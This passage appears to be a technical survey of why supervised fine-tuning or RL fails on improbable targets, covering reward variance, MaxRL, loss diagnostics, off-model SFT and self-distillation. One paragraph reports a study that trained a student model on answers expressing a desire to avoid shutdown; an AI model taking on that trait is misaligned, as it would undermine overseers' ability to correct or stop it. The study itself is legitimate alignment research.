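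The same pattern appeared in text generation with GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small and old models. Three of seven datasets had many prompts on which the reward was low and hardly varied. A short SFT phase helped, but a higher learning rate, sampling more randomly and a bonus for variety did not. On questions about stories, SFT on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps let RL reach 96% of the reward it got after a full SFT phase. SFT only had to make the right kind of answer common enough for RL to find it.

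Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient is small when the reward varies little, but their theorem does not show that more variation leads to more progress. *MMR1* (2025) later proved that, under some smoothness assumptions, the expected improvement from one update is at least proportional to the variance of the reward.

GRPO, now the standard algorithm, reduces the disadvantage of rare outputs by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With very large groups, the push on "cold grey iron" under the exact-match reward would rise from 0.001 to 0.03. Under the similarity reward it would be only 0.005, because the near miss accounts for most of the spread. Partial credit can therefore hinder as well as help someone who needs the exact target.

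Real groups are small, however, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are equal. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the group size. For "cold grey iron" and eight rollouts, it is over 99%. The paper's remedy is to choose prompts the model solves about half the time, which helps training in general but not with a particular difficult target. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a GRPO run on mathematics problems. In that run, 59% of training steps had groups with identical rewards, and the share rose as training went on. That count includes groups in which every answer was right.

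More detailed rewards don't necessarily help a model that never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a map with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. The model never succeeded. Plain RL failed, and so did three methods meant to help in such cases, two of which score individual steps. These two methods scored a step by whether continuations from it reached the answer, so when none did, every step got the same score. When Prakash and Buvanesh scored the steps with a stronger model that could solve the task, the scores varied, but the trained model degenerated into repeating characters.

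Mixing in easier maps with five branches of five nodes worked. A model trained only on those maps solved about 65% of the large ones, so the skill carried over. Other easy maps didn't help. The model learned to check two branches and stop when the maps had two long branches, and to look the answer up directly when they had five very short ones. Both behaviours were rewarded but didn't lead on to the target behaviour.

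### Putting the weight back

If the factor 1/p lets SFT learn improbable targets, RL could use it too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Ordinary RL maximises p, the chance that the model answers a prompt correctly. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximise ln p, whose gradient is 1/p times the gradient of p, so prompts that the model rarely solves count for much more.

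This p is the total probability of every output that ends in a correct answer, rather than the probability of one text. Suppose a question has a thousand correct solutions and the policy writes each with probability 0.0001. The chance of a correct answer is 0.1, so MaxRL's weight is 10. SFT on one of those solutions has an implicit weight of 10,000. MaxRL reinforces whichever correct solutions the policy already writes, whereas SFT trains it to reproduce the teacher's solution.

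To estimate the gradient of ln p, Tajwar and colleagues use the identity

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, and more rollouts make it possible to include more terms. The calculation turns out to be very simple: average the gradients of the successful rollouts, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. That amounts to SFT on the policy's own correct answers. With the group average subtracted, a correct rollout in a group of 16 gets the following advantage:

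| Correct rollouts | Reward minus average | GRPO | MaxRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0 | none | none | none |

As the last row shows, MaxRL still gets no signal when no rollout succeeds, so its average weight falls well short of 1/p when successes are very rare. If p is 0.001, the average weight is about 16 with 16 rollouts and only about 640 with 1,024. SFT applies the full weight of 1,000 in one pass over the target. Someone who wants that exact text and already has it would gain nothing from MaxRL with an exact-match reward, which needs a very large number of rollouts to approach the SFT gradient.

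Image classification shows this equivalence directly, since cross-entropy and MaxRL have the same goal there. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL with enough samples closely followed cross-entropy training, while ordinary RL made no real progress even with 1,024 samples per image. The longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks where cross-entropy is not available. On mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per prompt beat ordinary RL with 128. MaxRL learned more slowly at first on school mathematics with a small fixed dataset, but it overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data and kept more variety in its answers. It also matched or beat GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

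Whether 1/p is the best weight is still in dispute. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, treats it as one of a range of possible weights and shows that weighting rare successes more heavily makes the updates noisier, so the best choice depends on the metric and the number of rollouts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared weightings on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models solved the largest share of problems at least once in 100 attempts when training concentrated on prompts with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4, rather than on the hardest prompts. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's scaling and GRPO's, though only from early runs without proper controls. The case for giving hard prompts more weight than ordinary RL does looks solid, but there is less support for using exactly 1/p.

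MaxRL also needs a yes-or-no reward, so a similarity score would have to be converted into one, for example by counting anything above 0.5 as a success. In the sea example, both "cold grey" phrases would then pass, p would be 0.1, and in the limit of many rollouts the pushes would be 0.89 on "steel" and 0.009 on "iron". The threshold makes learning faster, but the model would mostly learn the near miss, "steel".

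### Strong pushes that still fail

A large gradient doesn't guarantee learning. The push of 1 − p shrinks as the policy learns a target and p rises, but if the policy can't learn the target, p stays low and the push stays close to 1 throughout training, moving parameters that the rest of the model also uses. On the figfont puzzles, cross-entropy loss brought Qwen2.5-7B to 35% but left three other models at about 1% or less. Two of these were much smaller, which suggests limited capacity. The third, LLaMA-3.1-8B, is slightly larger than the Qwen model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

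Too few examples cause a different failure. Training hard on one target makes that text likely, but doesn't teach the model which features of the text matter for other prompts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) quantifies this for a simplified linear model. In the worst case, whatever the loss function, reaching an error rate ε takes on the order of 1 ÷ (γ²ε) labelled examples, where γ measures how clearly the right token is separated from the wrong ones. For γ = 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, that is roughly 2,000 examples.

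Finally, the push can damage abilities the model already had. In one test by Wu and colleagues, SFT on general-purpose responses lowered a coding model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 62.2% to 54.9%. DFT, which uses a gentler loss function, avoided that drop. But in experiments with models already trained to follow instructions, *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) found that changing the loss function could not make up for targets far from what the model would write itself, and that the targets had to change too.

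## Testing whether a target is too hard to imitate

A target's loss before training can't show whether the policy could learn it. Someone with a set of examples can get some of the evidence they need from the model's probabilities and existing outputs, without any training, and the rest from a short SFT run.

### Loss per token

The first thing to measure is the average loss per token on each target and on the model's own outputs, rather than total probability, which is tiny for any long text. A 300-token target in which every token has probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, but its perplexity is only 2, so these numbers give no reason to expect SFT to work poorly.

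An average can still hide the few hard steps of a long proof. Suppose a 300-token proof has 297 tokens with probability 0.9 and three key tokens with probability one in a million. Its perplexity is about 1.3, lower than the first target's, but it is probably the harder target. The three key tokens account for more than half of its loss. *TuneAhead* (2026), which describes a way to predict fine-tuning results before training, uses the standard deviation of the token losses as well as their mean. Reading the least probable tokens in a few targets is also useful.

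A token's rank adds something that its probability doesn't show. A token with probability 0.01 could be the model's second choice or its 99th. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, fine-tuned five students on solutions that 11 teachers wrote for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. For each solution they added up the ranks of the tokens, counting any rank above 100 as 100, and divided by the total loss. A low ratio means that the tokens are surprising but still near the top of the student's list. These are the results for six of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student:

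| Teacher | Loss per token before SFT | Rank ÷ loss | Accuracy after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

The best solutions were moderately surprising. Across the five students, the strength of the rank correlation with final accuracy averaged 0.49 for the loss and 0.86 for the ratio. Estimating the ratio took only 200 solutions per teacher. But the ratio only ranks teachers against each other, so it doesn't show whether training on any of their solutions will work. Yang and colleagues have tested it only on mathematical solutions.

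### Content and wording

A high loss can come from a target's content or from its wording. Let c be the content, meaning whatever another output would need to share with the target to count as the same answer. Then:

p(target) = p(c) × p(target | c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of all outputs with that content. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

loss on the target = −ln p(c) − ln p(target | c) = content cost + wording cost

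The 300-token target with probability 0.5 per token has a total loss of 208 nats. If 5% of the policy's rollouts have the same content as the target, the content accounts for −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats, and the teacher's wording accounts for the other 205.

Counting the rollouts that contain the content doesn't work when the content is rare. If none of 1,000 rollouts contains it, its probability is probably below 0.3%. Its negative log-probability is then at least 5.8 nats, but it could be 6 or 200.

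Paraphrasing gives a limit in the other direction, an upper limit on how much of the target's loss comes from its content. A tester can show the student the target, have it restate the content in its own words, and then measure the loss on the restatement without the target in the prompt. Since the restatement is one of the outputs with the right content, p(c) is at least as large as the restatement's probability. If the restatement has a total loss of 60 nats, the content accounts for at most 60 nats of the target's loss and the original wording for at least 148. With several paraphrases, the one with the lowest total loss gives the tightest limit.

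Much of that 60 nats may come from ordinary variation in phrasing. If the student's own answers average 0.25 nats per token, a 200-token restatement would total about 50 nats even with familiar content. That leaves roughly 10 nats for the content itself, which means the student would produce it in about one rollout in 22,000. This figure is an estimate, not a limit. The tokens that are still improbable in the restatement often show which steps are hard for the student. Someone has to check that the restatement still contains those steps, because the student can easily leave out the hard ones.

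What counts as content depends on the purpose of the training. With the terse lower-case notes from earlier, the model is meant to learn the style, and rewriting them as polished paragraphs would remove it.

If most of the loss comes from wording that doesn't matter, the trainer can use a similarity reward that ignores phrasing or have the student rewrite the targets. If most of it comes from content, rewording won't help much, and the student needs smaller steps, practice at the underlying skill or more capacity.

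de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of wording by keeping the content similar and changing the writer. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that showed either concern for animals or a desire to avoid shutdown. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them with fuller reasoning. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites. It picked up the intended trait more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewrites, however, so familiar wording has a cost. The damage didn't depend on how able the writer was. Rewrites by the stronger model Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's own.

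When the content is the problem, it helps to know which part of the solution the student can't follow. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) revealed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and had the student finish it, with four attempts from each point. A student that succeeds from 75% but not from 25% can do the last part but is missing an earlier step, while one that fails from all three points can't currently follow the solution. Across 1,000 solutions, Qwen3 students reached the right answer in 71% of attempts at 0.6 billion parameters, 85% at 1.7 billion and 92% at 4 billion.

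The trainer should also have the student try the problem with none of the solution revealed, because a student that can solve it alone will seem able to follow almost any solution. A low score doesn't prove that a target is out of reach. The 0.6-billion-parameter student had the lowest score but gained the most from distillation that matched the teacher's probabilities, improving by 4.3 percentage points on olympiad problems.

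### A small fine-tuning run

The next check is a small SFT run with some of the targets held out. If the loss falls on both the training targets and the held-out ones, the policy is learning something the two sets share. If it falls only on the training targets, the policy is memorising them. If even the training loss stays high, the policy may lack capacity, the run may be too short, or the targets may contain choices that nobody could predict.

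Memorisation is a weak warning sign, because a model can memorise its training set and still get better at reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B for the same number of updates on datasets of different sizes. One pass over 51,200 long reasoning examples led to an average accuracy of 17% on three hard benchmarks. Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples led to 39%, even though the model had memorised its training set and its held-out loss was rising. Part of the difference arose because models finished only 24% of their answers after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32. Too much repetition can reduce accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128. Nobody has yet explained why memorisation coincides with better reasoning here.

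Held-out loss can't replace a test of the task itself, because a model's wording can move far from the reference answers while most of its answers are still right. In one run in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), perplexity on the reference answers rose to 16 while accuracy on the same test stayed above 70%.

Task success can also mislead if the run is very short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, but some of its other abilities had improved little or got worse. After eight passes it outperformed the original model on those as well, with GPQA up from 44% to 63%. Responses became much longer early in training, when performance was often at its worst, and shortened as performance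 recovered. Long responses in a small run are therefore a reason to train longer before deciding that SFT has failed. Weaker models trained on the same data improved little or got worse even at mathematics, and tended to write long responses without reasoning better.

A model can also learn the style of its target before the skill. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B directly on human solutions to the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a full pass, the model's score on those same questions had fallen well below its starting point. It had apparently picked up the solutions' terse style first and only later memorised the answers.

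The comparison should always include the student before any training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added this baseline to earlier distillation experiments and found that distillation had made most of the students worse. More training data doesn't always help. In the experiments of *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), performance peaked at 240 examples. With 1,920, the results depended heavily on how well the model could already recall the material.

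Finally, the trainer should test abilities unrelated to the targets. If these drop, the learning rate (the size of each update) is the easiest cause to rule out. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the student's average on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11 to 14 points, whether the teacher or the student had written the training text. With forward KL, the student did almost as well on the target task at the lower rate. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* also recommends a smaller rate for ordinary SFT, but notes that this doesn't always remove all the damage.

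### Letting the student do it another way

The block-stacking robot could build towers slowly, but neither its loss nor its copies of the person's movements would have revealed that. Researchers can check a language model for a similar ability by sampling many attempts and seeing whether any complete the task by a different method. The prompt has to allow other methods, for example by letting the model write out its working when it multiplies twelve-digit numbers.

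A method that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 300 attempts. Someone should also read the successful attempts, because some may be lucky guesses. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question have a 99% chance of including the right answer.

Occasional success means the student can do the task even if it can't imitate the target, so RL has something to reinforce. If the student never succeeds in several hundred attempts, the remaining option is to reward similarity to the target, which helps only if resembling the target more closely leads towards a solution. The check is worth repeating after SFT. If the student then succeeds on a smaller share of attempts but still solves as many problems as before when given a hundred attempts at each, SFT has made the ability less reliable without destroying it.

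Success over many attempts also helps predict what later RL can achieve. In one set of Llama3-8B runs in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Success over many attempts and loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors. With some models, extra passes over the data raised the score after SFT but lowered it after RL. A rising held-out loss is therefore more worrying if RL comes next than if SFT is the last step.

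### When the teacher's style does the damage

Unrelated abilities can also drop because the teacher reasons in a different style from the student. In May 2026, researchers investigated this in *off-model SFT*, which is SFT on text written by a different model. De la Fuente and Conmy later built on their work.

The researchers trained student models on teacher models' answers to requests from Alpaca, a general chat dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

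Most students kept their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs only a one-token answer. Some did much worse on olympiad problems and on the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, which usually need long reasoning. The size of the drop varied greatly between pairs of models. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

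Imitating Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also damaged the Qwen models, and a line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted substantial damage even when teacher and student were equally able. This counts against one of the four explanations the researchers considered, that the students were imitating teachers less able than themselves.

The perplexity of a teacher's text under the student only weakly predicted the damage from training on it. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm. This is evidence against the idea that the damage came from high-perplexity text changing the weights erratically.

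The researchers trained students on an equal mix of the students' own answers, under a prompt labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, under a prompt labelled mode B. The students then reasoned as well as before in mode A and worse only in mode B. If SFT had simply added noise to the weights, they should have got worse in both modes.

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that off-model SFT makes the student reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, for example, but stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers. Several other results fit this explanation:

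- A little SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance.
- Beginning a damaged Qwen model's answer with text from the original Qwen model improved the result much faster than the same text improved Llama models.
- Qwen3 models that trained on the teacher's answers with their reasoning mode off kept their abilities when they reasoned at test time.
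- Putting examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompt, then removing them for the test, reduced the damage for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did less for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B.
- Students that trained on their own answers in the voice of a pirate lost little, except on IFEval.

The researchers describe their main pieces of evidence as weak individually but compelling together. The first is the strongest, because training on a little general chat could hardly have taught olympiad mathematics from scratch, so most of the ability must have survived. Some damage may go deeper, though. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes and didn't fully recover. RL also restored performance less consistently than the students' own text did.

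The number lists are weaker evidence against perplexity than they appear. Expected cross-entropy can't fall below the teacher's entropy, so even a student that matches the teacher perfectly has an expected loss of ln 900, or about 6.8 nats, on a random three-digit number. The perplexity is high because the numbers are unpredictable rather than unfamiliar, so SFT has little to change. The test is evidence against raw perplexity as the cause of the damage, but not against the part of the perplexity that training can remove.

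### Studies in which perplexity predicts success

For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than example length or topical similarity to the benchmark did.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the off-model study. Harada and colleagues compared datasets as different as chat, code and reading comprehension, so format and subject varied along with perplexity. The off-model study mostly kept the prompts fixed and changed who wrote the responses. Harada and colleagues also started from base models, which had no carefully trained reasoning style to lose, and they measured overall gains instead of damage to one kind of reasoning.

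The relationship a study finds between perplexity and accuracy also depends on the range of perplexity it covers. In the table for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rises and then falls as perplexity increases. A study that covers only the upper part of that range will find that low perplexity is best, one that covers only the lower part will find that high perplexity is best, and one that covers both may find only a weak relationship. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) found perplexity insufficient for a different task, choosing the best of several versions of a model to fine-tune.

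The gap between student and teacher is another disputed predictor. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better after training on short solutions, while larger ones did better after training on long solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34% with short solutions and 27% with long ones, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59% with short solutions and 73% with long ones. Training on the long solutions mainly changed the ranks of stylistic tokens such as "wait" and "But". *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still cites as established the finding that small students learn better from short solutions.

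Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated these experiments with an untrained baseline. Most of the students had got worse, so the comparison was largely between larger and smaller declines, which makes it more like the off-model study than it first appears. Li, Yue and colleagues also trained for only two passes, which may be too few for long solutions, though Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little even with more.

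Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation usually helped on these tasks. A larger teacher seemed to disadvantage the smallest students on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked, but long solutions did so on only two of ten. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did better than the other's or about as well. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so the individual counts are uncertain.

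Similarity between teacher and student may matter more than their sizes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen student of similar size. The model family may not be the only cause, because the Gemma student had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen student was a base model. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered far more than who wrote the text, but their teachers and students came from the same family, so their result may not apply when the styles differ more.

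Perplexity is therefore useful for finding targets to inspect, but not for deciding whether SFT will work. A short SFT run with the right comparisons is better evidence of that.

### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole text is extremely improbable but its loss per token is ordinary | The text is long | Try SFT |
| The loss is high on the target but much lower on the student's restatement | Unfamiliar wording | Reword the targets, unless the wording is the lesson |
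| A few steps stay improbable in the restatement | Missing knowledge or skill | Reveal part of the solution to find the missing step, then teach it separately |
| Training loss stays high after a longer run | Too little capacity, or unpredictable targets | Sample the student's own attempts, then try easier targets or a larger student |
| Held-out loss rises while task success improves | Memorised wording along with useful learning | Continue until task success levels off, or stop earlier if RL comes next |
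| Task success falls early and responses get longer | Too little training, or copying of style without the skill | Train longer, then try shorter targets if there is no recovery |
| Unrelated abilities drop | Learning rate too high | Repeat the run with a lower rate |
| Long reasoning still suffers at the lower rate, but short answers don't | The teacher's reasoning style | Train briefly on the student's own answers and see whether the ability returns |
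| The student sometimes succeeds by its own route | The task is within reach, even if the target isn't | Consider RL with a reward for the result or the content |
| The student never succeeds in several hundred attempts | The task may be out of reach for now | Start with easier tasks or use a more capable student |

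## Making imitation easier before changing the method

When SFT struggles in a test run, the demonstrations are the easiest thing to change. If that isn't enough, the trainer can have the student write its own attempts and use a teacher's probabilities to correct them. Both approaches take their training signal from the teacher, so nobody has to design a reward.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns the idea of an easier demonstration into a game between a person, a machine and a judge, which is a second machine learning system. A round goes like this:

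1. The person and the machine each attempt the task.
2. The judge guesses who made each attempt.
3. The machine adjusts so that the judge will take it for the person.
4. The person adjusts so that the judge will take them for the machine, but must still complete the task every time.

The rounds continue until the judge can't tell the two apart, or until one of the players can't adjust any further.

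Suppose the block-stacking robot starts by failing every time. The person never fails in this game, so the judge learns that a standing tower means a person. To fool the judge, the robot has to build towers, which it can only do slowly. The judge then learns that slow towers come from the robot, so the person slows down too. Now the robot is building towers, and the judge can only guess who built them. An ordinary adversarial judge pushed the same robot towards failing, because the person sometimes failed and almost never stacked slowly.

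In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion post on Arbital, Christiano describes a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star that the machine can't learn to collect. The judge may learn that anyone who collects a star is a person. A machine trained to fool this judge may keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could match the person's score another way. The person can fix this by looking at the judge's rule and then no longer collecting stars.

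The machine can only learn what both players can do, which Christiano calls their intersection. This can be much less than either can do alone. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the judge can always tell them apart and the machine learns nothing, although both can move. More generally, the judge attributes some ways of doing the task to the person and the rest to the machine. The game fails if each player can only do the task in the ways attributed to that player.

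The game needs a judge that can tell success from failure, and the person must be able to read the judge's rule or discover it by trial and error. The game also takes a lot of the person's time. Christiano accepts these drawbacks mainly for safety, because no part of the system searches for actions with particular consequences in the world. He also points out that researchers already make imitation easier informally, by choosing tasks and methods that the available systems can imitate. For the small model that has to multiply twelve-digit numbers, this would mean writing out the long multiplication in the targets.

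### Rewriting or choosing the targets

A student language model can do much of the rewriting itself. The earlier test used its restatements to separate content from wording. Once someone has checked them, those restatements can replace the original targets in SFT. This takes one extra generation per target. It fails if the student can't restate the target accurately, or if the student was meant to learn the teacher's wording.

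Text in the student's own style tends to do less damage. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares training a model that handles both images and text on reasoning from its own GRPO rollouts with training it on reasoning from GPT-4o. The model's own reasoning had lower perplexity and caused less forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) suggests this may be because a model can learn likely tokens with little change to its parameters, while unlikely tokens move the parameters in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour. This is only a hypothesis, and the off-model SFT results count against a simple version of it.

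Even training a model on its own text can make it worse. Thinking Machines sampled answers to chat prompts from Qwen3-32B and then ran SFT on the same model with them. Every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, even though the training shouldn't change anything on average because the policy already matches the data. One possible reason is that each batch differs slightly from the policy by chance, so the updates move the policy and the fixed dataset gradually becomes off-policy.

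The trainer can also edit a teacher's reasoning and test each version on the student. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a frozen copy of the student predicts the answer from each edited version. The method discards versions that lead to a wrong answer, then keeps the one that gives the correct answer the highest score. If no version passes, it uses a draft whose answer was correct, or the answer alone. A version that almost states the answer could pass without teaching the student how to reach it.

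If several teachers have solved the same problem, the trainer can pick the solution to which the student assigns the highest probability. This requires several solutions per problem, but scoring them takes little compute. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) similarly selects among the correct answers of 30 teachers by how well they suit the student.

How the trainer measures likelihood can greatly affect the student's accuracy. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) pools solutions from three teachers and compares two scores for choosing among them. One averages the student's log-probability over the whole text, and the other scores the reasoning locally, step by step. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student, average accuracy was 44.5% before training, 63.2% with solutions chosen by the whole-text score and 72.6% with the local score. Training on every solution from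 the best single teacher gave 71.9%, slightly less than choosing from all three with the local score.

Choosing the text most likely under the student model can be taken too far, because the student learns little from text it would have generated anyway. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best teacher for Qwen2.5-7B was neither the largest nor the one whose text had the lowest loss under that model.

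### Letting the student teach itself from a demonstration

Rewritten targets are still fixed texts, so they contain no examples of how to continue from the student's own mistakes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, address this with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs only the demonstrations and the model itself. One copy of the model acts as the teacher, with a prompt containing the question, the demonstration and a request to write its own answer. The student, which sees only the question, writes an attempt, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

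With reverse KL as the loss, this is equivalent to RL with the following reward for each token:

reward = ln(probability with the demonstration ÷ probability without it)

In the sea example, the policy follows "cold grey" with "iron" 1% of the time and with "steel" 99% of the time. Suppose these probabilities become 60% and 40% when the model is given the demonstration "cold grey iron". The reward for "iron" is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.01), or about +4.1, and the reward for "steel" is about −0.9. This is a kind of similarity reward, but what counts as similar depends on how the demonstration changes the model's own predictions.

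The method therefore depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on ToolAlpaca, where a model must choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and 100% with one. The second figure is less impressive because the prompt contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the demonstrations.

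The researchers trained the model on tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning. SDFT beat SFT on all three, and the advantage remained when they counted a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded. They also used articles to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. They tested it with direct questions about facts in the articles and indirect questions that required those facts but didn't name the event.

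| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT also caused much less forgetting. It was the only method tested that taught the new tasks without a significant drop on six general benchmarks. DFT, which gives less weight to improbable tokens, caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a noticeable amount. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each one soon after training moved to the next.

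SDFT can also protect a model's reasoning when the demonstrations contain none. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical task before training. SFT on these demonstrations shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its score to 23.5%. SDFT shortened its responses by only 9% and raised its score to 43.7%.

Small models get less from SDFT because they learn less from examples in the prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while the 7-billion version did 4 points better and the 14-billion version 7 points better. SDFT also did not work well for turning a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does, so it suits targets close to the model's current behavior. Students sometimes picked up stray phrases from the teacher, such as "Based on the text…". The researchers suppressed these by ignoring the loss on the first few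 tokens.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. Some of the benefit is available with less computation. On tool use, SFT on answers written by the teacher copy did better than SFT on the original demonstrations, though not as well as SDFT. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the teacher but compares the teacher and student copies on the demonstration instead of on a new attempt by the student. This avoids generating text, but the student no longer trains on its own mistakes.

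### Does the demonstration do the teaching?

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge two methods closely related to SDFT. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher copy receives one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), it receives a reference solution.

The original test of SDPO on programming used the same problems for training and evaluation. Adhinarta and colleagues trained three models and tested them on new problems. GRPO raised scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. When they trained Qwen3-8B on one science subject, SDPO lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO caused no such drop.

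Replacing OPSD's reference solution with one for a different problem, or removing it, made little difference to the scores. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, it averaged 65.0% on three mathematics competitions after training with the right solution, 65.1% with a wrong one and 65.3% with none. With that reasoning switched off, OPSD raised the score from 19.3% to 33.1%, mainly because the teacher still reasoned at length and the student copied it. Ordinary SFT reached 50.0%.

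*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. Its teacher is given a solution that agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. SFT on that solution gained 1.4 points, while self-distillation gained 10.5. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning about the problem at hand. Training collapsed within a few steps when the teacher shared the student's changing parameters, so the method uses a frozen copy. SDFT instead uses a slowly updated average of the student's parameters.

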